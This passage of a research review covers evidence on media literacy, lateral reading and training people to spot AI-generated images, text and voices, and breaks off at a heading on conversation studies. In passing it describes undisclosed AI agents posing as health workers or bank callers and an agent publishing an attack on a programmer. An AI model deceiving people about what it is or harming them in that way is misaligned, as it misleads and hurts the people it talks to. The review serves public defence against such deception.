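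Publication bias probably inflates the averages as well, because researchers are less likely to submit studies that find no effect and journals are less likely to accept them. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises this possibility for research on health literacy teaching. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, makes it harder to hide or reshape a disappointing result, but only 22 of the 80 experiments in the review by Droog and colleagues were preregistered. The tips experiments by Guess and colleagues were preregistered, and their effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.11 are well below most of the averages.

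Effects vary widely between studies, which even an accurate average would not show. *Fostering Media Literacy* (d'Haenens, Vissenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected 678 measured effects from 119 studies. About 43% were not significant, and 13% were large. These include effects on outcomes such as body image and health, but the results were similar for media literacy and digital skills alone, where 42% of effects were absent or harmful.

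The effects varied with age. Among children under 12, 30% were large. Of the 61 effects among adults, none were large, one was medium-sized, and 61% were not significant. Huang, Jia and Yu likewise found that college students gained more than adults recruited through online work platforms. An average that includes many pupils and students is therefore a poor guide to what a public campaign would do for working adults or pensioners.

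### Does longer teaching work better?

The reviews disagree about whether longer teaching works better. Huang, Jia and Yu found larger effects from several sessions than from one, and so did the older meta-analysis of 51 interventions. Blair and colleagues found no evidence that intensive teaching worked better than brief tips in the Global South. Of the nine interventions they reviewed, four had positive effects, and only one of the four was intensive.

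Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as long. Blair and colleagues classed Badrinathan's single hour as intensive because a trainer taught it in person. They classed a Kenyan course that sent people one text message a day for five days as intermediate. Counting sessions instead favours repeated teaching. Only two of the nine interventions taught people over several sessions, the Kenyan course and a course of several weeks for Nigerian students, and both worked. Of the seven that taught people once, two worked, two had no effect and three had mixed results. The later Bihar course also taught people repeatedly and worked.

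Still, this is weak evidence that repetition was the cause. The Nigerian participants were university students, and the Kenyans were English-speaking Facebook users who had responded to advertisements, so both groups may have been easier to teach. Amar and colleagues also doubt the Nigerian result because of the trial's size, attendance problems and contact between the groups. The fairest test would give the same lesson to one group in a single session and to another over several weeks, and none of these trials did that.

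Schoenberger, a journalist who reported on the Bihar trial, writes that Badrinathan's next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools. The comparison may show what makes a course work, though not necessarily whether its length matters.

Longer courses may work better, but they take far more time. The Bihar course took six hours of teaching per student and had an effect of 0.32, while Facebook's tips took a few minutes and had an effect of 0.11 among Indians online. Blair and colleagues recommend short lessons that organisers can repeat cheaply, timed just before an election or another event that attracts false stories. That advice is harder to apply to AI agents because they may contact people at any time.

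### Judging the message and judging the speaker

Most of the skills in these lessons are for judging the content of a message. Students learn to distrust sensational headlines, notice emotional language, spot faulty reasoning and check claims on a fact-checking website. These skills could help people decide how much to rely on an AI agent, because they apply to claims from any source. But they can't show whether the speaker is an AI. An agent that calmly gives correct information about a solar battery would pass these checks, while a human scammer might fail them all.

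Some lessons teach people to think about sources. Students in Bihar learned which authorities to consult on which subjects, such as community health workers for medical questions, and became better at judging sources by 0.21 standard deviations. The test measured how much they trusted doctors, government notices, rumours and forwarded WhatsApp messages. This skill helps only when the source is what it appears to be, and an undisclosed AI agent can claim to be a health worker. Lateral reading goes further by having people look up who is behind a page.

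The Bihar course also taught students not to believe information just because it came from somebody of their own ethnic group. This advice may apply more directly to AI agents. An operator can give an agent whatever accent and background will make listeners feel at home, such as the broad Australian voice used to call Gooley, so sounding familiar is no reason to trust a caller.

One study that Anstead and colleagues reviewed tried to teach people to recognise bots, which are automated accounts. Calvo, Cano-Orón and Abengozar (2020) ran a workshop in Spain on identifying Twitter bots for 55 people aged 18 to 29. Afterwards, participants used a wider range of criteria but were slightly less accurate, and they made more errors when the criteria were more complex. The study was small, and Twitter bots are much simpler than agents that hold a conversation. But it suggests that giving people more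 signs to look for can leave them less certain without making them better at recognising a machine.

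## Does teaching people to check the source work better than teaching them to examine the message?

Teaching people to check who is behind a message probably improves their judgement more than teaching them to look for warning signs in it. But the advantage is smaller and less certain than results from schools and colleges suggest. Simply telling people to search online can make them believe false stories. The evidence again concerns websites, news and social media posts, not AI agents.

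### How fact-checkers read

Lateral reading comes from a study of how experts judge websites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated the same sites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its website has an official-looking logo and, at a quick glance, appears to belong to a neutral medical organisation.

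Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. The historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College. Fact-checkers averaged 2 on a scale from 0 to 2 for their conclusions about the College's site, while historians averaged 0.7 and students 0.16.

One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, typed the organisation's name into Google and opened its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to newspaper reports and critics. The fact-checker returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, knowing who had published it. Most of the students and historians read "vertically", staying on the site and judging it by features its owner controlled, while the fact-checkers read "laterally", opening new browser tabs. The fact-checkers also looked through the search results instead of clicking on the first one.

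One American college course teaches source checking as a routine of four "moves": students look for trusted coverage of the same claim, find the original version of a story or picture, investigate the source, and start again if they get stuck.

A lesson plan in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) shows how a page's appearance can make a source seem more or less trustworthy than it is. The teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation by its website, which has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. Students then search elsewhere and find that it is a respected charity that an independent evaluator rates as highly cost-effective. The lesson then turns to a tweet from a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned the doctor three times about illegal claims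 for products.

### Trials in schools and colleges

Wineburg and colleagues tested such lessons in high schools in an urban American district. Teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course, while 228 students in other classes had the regular course. Both groups judged real online content before and after, including a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more. A pilot with 441 students had led the researchers to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

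*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who learned the four moves with 94 who took the usual civics course at a public university in the north-eastern United States. Four instructors taught both kinds of class, so that differences between teachers would not be mistaken for effects of the training. The trained students had six class sessions and three online assignments. All students judged four online items before and after, and the researchers scored their explanations from 0 to 4. Students got 1 for reacting to the content itself, 3 for searching elsewhere but reaching the wrong conclusion, and 4 for searching elsewhere and reaching the right one.

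After the course, the trained students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. The effect size, calculated from these averages and their spread, is about 1.46, far larger than any in the general research on media literacy. It is so large partly because students earned points for searching, which hardly any of them did before the lessons. On average, the trained students searched and reached the right conclusion on only 1.07 of the four problems, compared with 0.03 for the others, and 39% of the trained students never did both on any problem. They did best on news stories (44% correct), where a search quickly turned up a fact-check or other coverage, and worst on messages from interest groups (14%).

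Students' own accounts were a poor guide to what they did. Before the course, they reported using these checks between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% searched and reached the right conclusion on at least one problem.

Online teaching had similar results. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, added four one-hour modules to a nutrition course, and the average score of 87 students rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The number who checked other sources when judging a climate website rose from 3 to 67, but only 36 of those 67 correctly questioned the site. The trial had no control group, although such a large change is unlikely to come from practice with the test alone.

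*Measuring what matters* reports the same pattern among 109 high school students after five lessons. Attempts to read laterally rose from 7% to 61%, but some students found out who was behind a climate website, as the lessons had taught them to do, and still drew the wrong conclusion. They trusted the site because engineers worked there or because it received money from companies like Exxon Mobil.

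### The average of 64 experiments

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 experiments on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The experiments tested lateral reading and three older approaches. Historical thinking teaches students to consider a document's author and period and compare it with other documents. Sourcing focuses on who made a document, when and why. Multiple document literacy teaches people to combine texts that may disagree.

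| Results included | Effect size (g) | Untrained people whom the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 66% |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | 71% |
| Historical thinking | 0.42 | 66% |
| Sourcing | 0.41 | 66% |
| Multiple document literacy | 0.35 | 64% |
| Tests of how people search | 0.51 | 69% |
| Tests of whether people judge credibility correctly | 0.29 | 61% |
| Lessons in schools | 0.42 | 66% |
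| Lessons in universities | 0.49 | 69% |
| Lessons in informal settings | 0.31 | 62% |

The overall average is fairly precise, with a margin of error from 0.35 to 0.49. But Fendt and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new experiment of the same kind would fall 95% of the time. It runs from −0.33 to 1.17. At the bottom of that range, the lesson would do harm, and the average trained person would outscore only 37% of untrained people, compared with 88% at the top. If effects follow a bell curve, about 13% of new experiments would have a negative effect.

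The interval is wide because the lessons ranged from five minutes to 90 hours, and the learners and tests also varied. Chance differences between samples explain only about an eighth of the variation in results. A school that adopts one of these courses can therefore expect some benefit, but the average is a poor predictor of how much.

Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but its lead is uncertain. If the approaches were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 9.3% of the time. That is below the 10% threshold Fendt and colleagues had set for significance, but above the usual 5%. Only 14 of the 64 experiments tested lateral reading, and they used different students and tests from the others.

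People's search behaviour improved more than their judgement of what was credible. Similarly, more of the nutrition students left the climate website than reached the right conclusion about it.

### Comparing source checks with message checks

The most direct comparison is *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, a preregistered online experiment with 1,336 people. Some participants learned to look for cues in the content, such as unusual formatting, while others learned to consult outside sources through lateral reading or reverse image search. Content cues mainly raised people's threshold for believing any news, making them more sceptical of true and false stories alike. Consulting outside sources made people better at telling true news from false, raising their trust in the former and lowering their belief in the latter.

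The 64 experiments provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Lessons that taught only source checks had an average effect of 0.48, compared with 0.37 for lessons that also covered content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Many other studies can't settle the question because they ask people to rate a headline or a screenshot. *Measuring what matters* points out that such tests measure only reactions to the content, since people can't leave it to investigate. In one test, participants were supposed to reject an invented tweet about a worldwide rise in left-wing extremism. People who rejected it on instinct would also reject a similar headline that *Foreign Policy* ran about far-right extremism, although a quick search would show that the magazine is credible.

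### A trial with the general public

Students are easier to teach than the public, so the strongest test of a public campaign is *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to read laterally to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both lessons sent people away from the page, so the trial compared checking the outlet with checking the claim, but did not compare either with examining the message.

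Both trained groups became slightly better at telling true from false, although some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks later, all groups, including the controls, had improved, and the trained groups no longer did clearly better. This may be because the untrained people caught up, perhaps through practice with the test, rather than because the trained people forgot the lessons.

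The trial also showed no sign that the training backfired, and both trained groups seemed to search for more information. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones.

Students may have gained so much more than the German adults partly because they practised for four to six hours, while the adults had only a short lesson. Fendt and colleagues estimate that every extra 100 minutes of teaching raises the effect of lateral reading by about 0.10. That estimate comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't prove that a longer lesson would have worked better in Germany.

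The tests also favoured the students. They judged a few items, knew that they could search, and often earned marks for searching even if they reached the wrong conclusion. Hardly any of them had read laterally before, so they had plenty of room to improve. The German trial measured discernment, which is harder to improve.

Motivation probably matters too. The nutrition students earned points for completing their modules, while people at home usually get no reward for checking a story. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) tested a short infographic on reverse image search and found that incentives improved discernment and verification.

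Adults can apparently learn from longer courses. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes Learn to Discern, a Ukrainian training programme whose adult participants were 25% more likely to report checking several news sources 18 months later. They were also 13% more likely to identify a fake news story correctly. The second figure is better evidence because the American students' reports matched their behaviour so poorly.

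### When searching makes people believe false stories

Searching online is the central step of lateral reading, but it can make people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, also rated by professional fact-checkers, with or without searching online first. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the other four, the increase was 6.6 to 10.7 points, even when people searched months after publication.

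In the second experiment, participants judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

Aslett and colleagues explain this by "data voids", topics for which a search engine finds little reliable information. Writers of false stories often use distinctive phrases that reputable outlets don't, so searching for those phrases turns up similar stories. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and what Google returned. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none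 that mentioned only "famine" did.

Belief rose only among people whose search results included unreliable sites. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who search carefully may also judge carefully.

Searching also increased belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, where people mostly became more likely to believe whatever they had looked up. In the three experiments where people judged the same article twice, belief in true stories rose less than belief in false ones, so searching did more harm than good. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who watched misleading videos found them less credible after searching online.

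These experiments tested the effect of searching, not of teaching people how to search. People who learn lateral reading are taught to look up the publisher, choose among results and rely on trusted sites, which should keep them out of many data voids. The German trial supports this, since its participants learned a search strategy and showed no backfire. But a campaign that shortens the lesson to "look it up" leaves out the instructions that protect people.

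### Can people read an AI agent laterally?

None of these trials involved a conversation with an AI agent, so we can only infer whether lateral reading would help in one. The habit of ignoring appearances should carry over best, because an agent's accent, like a website's logo, is easy to choose.

Leaving to check a source is harder during a conversation than on a web page. Hanging up or not replying feels rude in a way that opening a new tab doesn't. The fact-checker's 80 seconds of research would be a long silence on a telephone call, so people would have to end the call before checking anything.

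Looking up who is behind a website only partly carries over to checking a call or message. The College owns its website, so looking up the College shows who is behind the site. A caller who claims to represent a bank may have no connection to it, and looking up the bank would show that it is respectable, which could make an impostor more convincing. People would have to contact the bank by a route they found themselves and ask whether it had made the call. The search experiments suggest why the route matters. People who typed in a false headline found more false stories, and someone who looks up the telephone number, link or slogan that an agent supplied may likewise find only what its operator put there.

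Lateral reading also relies on other people having written about the source. The College had a Wikipedia entry and years of press coverage, but an agent can use an account created that morning. When an agent attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, he could not trace the agent's operator. Even a successful search usually doesn't show whether the other party is an AI, since a genuine company may use agents, human staff or both.

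One task in the school trial comes closer to this situation. Wineburg and colleagues showed students a photograph, posted by an unknown user, that was supposedly of the effects of a war or a nuclear disaster. The right answer was that students had too little information to judge it. Someone who can't find out who is behind a call is in the same position, and can refuse to send money or share a password without deciding whether the voice was human.

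## Can people be trained to spot AI-generated images, voices and text?

People who can't find out who is behind a picture, a voice or a message can still look for signs that an AI made it. Short lessons can make them better at this, especially when they see the same kind of AI output that they later have to judge. The evidence is strongest for images, mixed for text and thin for voices. In all of the studies, people judged finished items one or two at a time, so the findings apply to conversations with AI agents only by analogy.

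### Tips, examples, games and practice

Geissler and colleagues compared five lessons on recognising AI-made images. Three taught the same five signs: anatomical errors such as merged fingers, an overly perfect look, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows or reflections, and socially or historically implausible scenes. One group read short written tips. A second read the same tips beside an AI-made picture of each error, including the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. A third played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture.

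The other two lessons contained no tips. In one, people judged ten images and learned after each whether they were right. In the other, they read a paragraph on how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-made. The researchers later ran a preregistered repeat with 600 new people.

| Lesson | AI images recognised, first study | Real images recognised, first study | AI images recognised, repeat | Real images recognised, repeat |
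|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 68% | 83% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Spot-the-error game | 66% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64% | 84% | 72% | 80% |

Both kinds of tips helped people recognise AI images in both studies. The illustrated tips helped most, adding about 13 percentage points each time. Neither practice with feedback nor the explanation of image generators made a significant difference in either study.

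The game had a significant effect only in the repeat, where its players also became worse at recognising real images. Calculated from the unrounded averages, their sensitivity (d'), or ability to tell real images from fake ones, was 1.43, compared with 1.45 for people who had no lesson. The game had only made players readier to call an image fake. The illustrated tips did improve people's skill, with a d' of 1.49 compared with 1.28 for no lesson in the first study, and 1.84 compared with 1.45 in the repeat.

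Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests of this were mostly inconclusive. The first study could not rule out that the illustrated tips lowered people's scores on real images by up to 9 points.

Ten practice images may be too few. In an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, people who received tips and then feedback on 128 faces improved their accuracy by about ten points, though only to slightly above chance. Explaining how generators work can also help if people see the process. Chen and colleagues showed people, step by step, how a real face turns into a synthetic one. This lesson and another that pointed out flaws improved recognition of synthetic faces by nearly 20 points, but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. Chen and colleagues suspect that people became more wary because the lessons included no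 real faces for comparison.

Other experiments suggest that examples can help. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a few examples raised people's accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on real ones. Bray and colleagues tested three kinds of training on faces: labelled examples, a list of flaws, and a list with reminders. The trained groups scored around 60% and the untrained group 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

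*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute lesson on ordinary people and on "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. The lesson pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then gave ten practice faces with feedback. Without training, ordinary participants recognised about 30% of the synthetic faces and super-recognizers 41%. The lesson improved both groups by similar amounts.

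The lesson also helped when people saw two faces at once and had to choose the AI-made one. Suspicion alone can't raise scores on this task, just as it can't in the Turing tests with two chats, so people must have become better at telling the faces apart.

### A longer lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested a more thorough lesson on 32 US government analysts. In 30 minutes, an expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, covering the same five kinds of error. The real images also had flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an AI made the picture. Half the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse.

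Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mainly because analysts became 14 points better at recognising real photographs. But these figures measure how much more one half of the analysts improved than the other. According to the paper's averages, those who started with set A went from 72% to 73%, while those who started with set B went from 68% to 78%. Set A seems to have been easier, so the first group moved on to harder images and the second to easier ones.

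Comparing scores on the same set avoids this problem. Analysts who saw set A after the lesson scored about 6 points higher than those who saw it before the lesson, and for set B the gap was about 5 points. By the same comparison, accuracy rose about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real photographs. The lesson therefore probably raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points, mostly by helping analysts recognise AI images.

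The most important finding, that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart, still holds. Kamali and colleagues also calculated d' from all the analysts' answers, and it rose by 0.36 without a significant change in response bias, while accuracy on real photographs didn't fall. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from practice, although the untrained people in Geissler's experiment did not improve between their two tests.

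Before the lesson, the analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on a larger set that included the same images, so their jobs gave them no obvious advantage.

### Matching the lesson to the generator

Different image generators make different mistakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these mistakes in 500 AI-made faces from five generators. Three of the generators, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the image generator in GPT-5, make pictures from written descriptions.

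The older systems often produced mismatched earrings or spectacles, or hair that merged with the skin. Guo and colleagues found no mismatched earrings or spectacles in the GPT-5 portraits, but more than half of those portraits looked too perfect, which none of the faces made by the three adversarial networks did.

The researchers then tested two kinds of lesson on 524 people. The general lesson covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The matched lesson covered one generator in a one-to-three-minute video and five practice questions. Both explained the correct answer to every question. Each person was tested on real faces and faces from one generator. For people given the matched lesson, this was the generator they had studied. The table shows accuracy on single images, real and AI-made together.

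| Generator | General lesson, before | General lesson, after | Matched lesson, before | Matched lesson, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

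The matched lesson was shorter than the general lesson but worked at least as well for every generator. Its advantage was clearest for the two newest, GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The matched lesson raised accuracy by 12 points for GPT-5, while the general lesson made almost no difference. The general lesson lowered accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The general lesson also lowered accuracy on real photographs in the StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 groups. The matched lessons caused no significant drop. Guo and colleagues suggest that a broad lesson leads people to treat a few common flaws as signs of AI in general. A long list also gives people more chances to find something odd in an ordinary photograph.

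The comparison between the lessons is more reliable than the measured gains. The second test used different pictures from the first, and the researchers do not report swapping the two sets for some participants, so the second test may have been easier or harder. This would affect both lessons equally, because everyone tested on a given generator saw the same pictures.

However, participants in the matched lesson learned the flaws of the same generator that had made their test pictures. People who see a suspicious portrait online don't know which generator made it, or whether any did. To prepare for all of them, they would have to study many generators, as participants in the general lesson were asked to do.

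### After two weeks and after five months

In the first study by Geissler and colleagues, people who had seen the illustrated tips recognised 68% of AI images two weeks later, compared with 64% for the untrained group. Their advantage had shrunk from 13 points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant. About three in ten participants didn't return for this follow-up. In the repeat study, people who had seen the tips recognised 78% after two weeks and the untrained group 69%, a significant advantage of nearly 9 points. None of the other lessons had a significant effect after two weeks in either study.

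Guo and colleagues retested people five months after the lesson and found no significant decline from their scores straight after it in any of 20 comparisons. Average changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4. Most people remembered at least some of the lesson, and the signs they still used most were unnatural skin and an overly perfect look.

The five-month follow-up is encouraging but weak evidence that the lessons lasted. Only 342 of the 524 participants came back, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The ten groups averaged about 34 returning participants each, too few to rule out a modest decline. The participants also saw the same test images as before. Results were similar on some new images, but Guo and colleagues had not matched these to the old ones in difficulty.

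The biggest gap is that there was no untrained group for comparison. People saw many more AI-made pictures in those five months and may have improved without any lesson. One result also suggests that stable scores don't always mean people remembered what they had learned. Scores rose most among people who had taken the general lesson and judged Stable Diffusion images. The lesson had made them worse, and five months later they were almost back to their original level, perhaps because they had forgotten the lesson.

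### Written text

Feedback has worked better with text than it did with Geissler's images. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 255 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words and asked them to pick the human-written passage in each pair. Both passages continued the same text, but the original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. One group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the other learned their results only at the end.

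Participants who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those who didn't. Using the formula for choosing between two items, those scores correspond to d' values of 0.55 and 0.20. The feedback group also improved during the test, so its average understates how well they could do by the end. Nobody told participants in either group what to look for.

Feedback may have helped here but not with images for several reasons. People had more practice, and in each pair they saw a human and an AI version of the same text, which makes the differences easier to notice. Milička and colleagues also measured learning during the practice, whereas Geissler and colleagues tested people on new images afterwards.

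Feedback also helped people judge how far to trust their own answers. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but high confidence went with high accuracy only in the feedback group. Without feedback, people who felt most certain were right less than half the time. One cause was a belief that the more readable passage must be the human's, when participants found the AI's passage easier to read about 70% of the time. Feedback weakened this belief but did not remove it.

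Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues that compared written instructions, annotated examples and labelled pairs of human and AI texts. All three improved people's scores, but only the annotated examples did so significantly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training in that experiment raised accuracy to only about 55%.

Later researchers have continued to use annotated examples. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), for instance, used them to show people that AI-written health advice may repeat details from the question almost word for word, or use "possibly" and "may" in the same sentence.

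The best human results come from people who had no training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to label articles of up to 1,000 words as human or AI-written and explain each decision. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing labeled 57% of AI articles as AI, but also 52% of human ones, so they were practically guessing. Five who often used them for writing or editing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to hide their origin.

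The frequent users knew which words language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The other readers took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

These five readers show that some people can do this well, but not that using AI more would make most people as good. The researchers first found one outstanding reader and then recruited four others with a similar background, so they may have picked people with a talent for the task. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did. That may be because their passages were much shorter, or because they asked about AI use in general and so counted people who never edit what a chatbot writes.

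Russell and colleagues also compiled the experts' explanations into a guide and tested whether GPT-4o could use it to detect AI-written articles. With the guide, GPT-4o caught 80% of the articles written by a newer model, o1-Pro, up from 57% without it. When the researchers had o1-Pro's articles rewritten to sound more human, GPT-4o caught only 3%, while the experts' majority vote caught them all. People might use the guide better than GPT-4o did, but the result suggests that a list of signs conveys only part of the experts' skill.

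### Voices

Researchers have tested few lessons on recognising AI-made speech, and the results are modest. In the experiment reported in *Warning* (2023), half of the listeners heard five labelled examples of synthetic speech before the test and could replay them. The others wrote about possible uses of the technology instead. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, listeners caught the fakes about 73% of the time, and the examples helped only slightly.

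Linguists have tried teaching people which features of spoken English can separate real speech from fake. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) describes one such lesson for undergraduates. According to *Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (2024), pilot studies of this approach made students more certain of their judgements. But greater certainty is useful only if accuracy rises too, and the Czech readers without feedback did worst when they felt surest. The survey concludes that short lessons on what to listen for reduce uncertainty but leave listeners unreliable.

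General security training does not seem to help either. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, nine of the 22 people who judged scam calls had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes. On average, they misjudged 9.6 of 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group. Nine people are too few to settle the question, and such programmes usually cover suspicious emails and links rather than synthetic voices.

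*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training sessions improved people's recognition of cloned voices. But it also describes one in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as a clone only 37% of the time. Knowing a person's voice may therefore do little to help people detect a clone of it.

### What happens when generators change

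A sign of AI is useful only if it is more common in AI output than in human work. Suppose, as an invented example, that mismatched earrings appear in 50% of AI portraits and 5% of real photographs. Someone who answers "AI" whenever they see them will catch half of the AI portraits and mislabel 5% of the real ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.64. If a newer generator makes the mistake in only 5% of its portraits, the same person will catch 5% of them and still mislabel 5% of the real photographs. Their d' falls to 0, even if they remember their training perfectly.

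An outdated sign of AI can even mislead people. If AI portraits come to have fewer flaws than real photographs, people who look for flaws will mistake real photographs for AI. The Czech readers who assumed that clear writing must be human were misled in a similar way.

In a study by Russell and colleagues, one of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of AI articles by earlier models, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, which appeared during the study, and none of the o1-Pro articles rewritten to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another expert, who relied heavily on a list of typical AI words, did worse on articles by Claude, which tends to use different words. This expert caught 80% of the Claude articles but also mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI.

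The other experts could still detect o1-Pro's text, apparently because they used many signs at once. They also began to look for evidence of a human author, such as repeated use of the plain word "says" where an AI would vary the verb. The ability to recognise human work may stay useful longer than the ability to spot an AI's mistakes, because human habits change more slowly than software. None of these experiments tested this directly.

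Images from newer generators aren't always harder to recognise. In the study by Guo and colleagues, untrained people did worst on StyleGAN2, the oldest generator tested. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 untrained people correctly classified 85% of portraits, which were either real or made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. The signs most closely linked to success were skin texture and a painting-like look, which people had apparently noticed for themselves.

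But the choice of pictures matters as much as the date. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, selected difficult images from the generator Midjourney, and 165 people were right only 54% of the time. They improved little when they tried again. Someone who wants to deceive others can also discard the pictures that look wrong.

Lessons therefore need regular updates, and some methods are easier to update than others. To update a list of signs, experts must find the new flaws, check that real items don't share them and rewrite the lesson. Guo and colleagues had to inspect 1,000 images to write their list, and the GPT-5 generator was more than a year old by the time their paper appeared. Practice with feedback needs only new examples labelled with the right answers, because learners find the signs themselves. This method is more promising for text than for images,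 where feedback alone didn't help.

### How these tests differ from meeting an AI agent

Participants in these experiments knew they were looking for AI, as did the untrained people in earlier tests. In the main experiments, between half and two-thirds of the items were AI-made. The analysts spent an average of 27 seconds on each image and could zoom in.

People get tired even when they have been warned about AI-generated content. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. They couldn't distinguish AI-written texts from human ones, and performance declined after about 30 items.

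The experiments also used finished items, so nobody could ask the other party a question. Being able to ask is the main advantage people have in a live conversation. Lessons on writing probably carry over best to AI agents, because agents' emails and forum posts are much like the texts in these experiments. But many such messages are short, and even with feedback the Czech readers were wrong about a third of the time on 100-word passages. Voice lessons are less likely to carry over, because people can't replay what a caller has just said.

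Lessons on images are the least help in telling whether one is talking to a human or an AI agent. An undisclosed AI agent can use a photograph of a real person as its profile picture, and a human can use an AI-made portrait out of shyness or to deceive. Someone who recognises the portrait as AI-made learns something about the account, but not whether a human is writing its messages.

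## Can people be trained to recognise an AI during a conversation?

A lesson in recognising AIs during a conversation could teach people what to listen for or what to ask, or give them practice. To test such a lesson, researchers would have to teach it to a random half of a group and then have everyone talk to humans and AIs without knowing which is which. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) recommended experiments on both training and particular questioning techniques, but such experiments are still very rare. The two closest studies are a school game that had live chat but no untrained group for comparison, and an experiment that had an untrained group but only had people read conversations.

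### The two closest experiments

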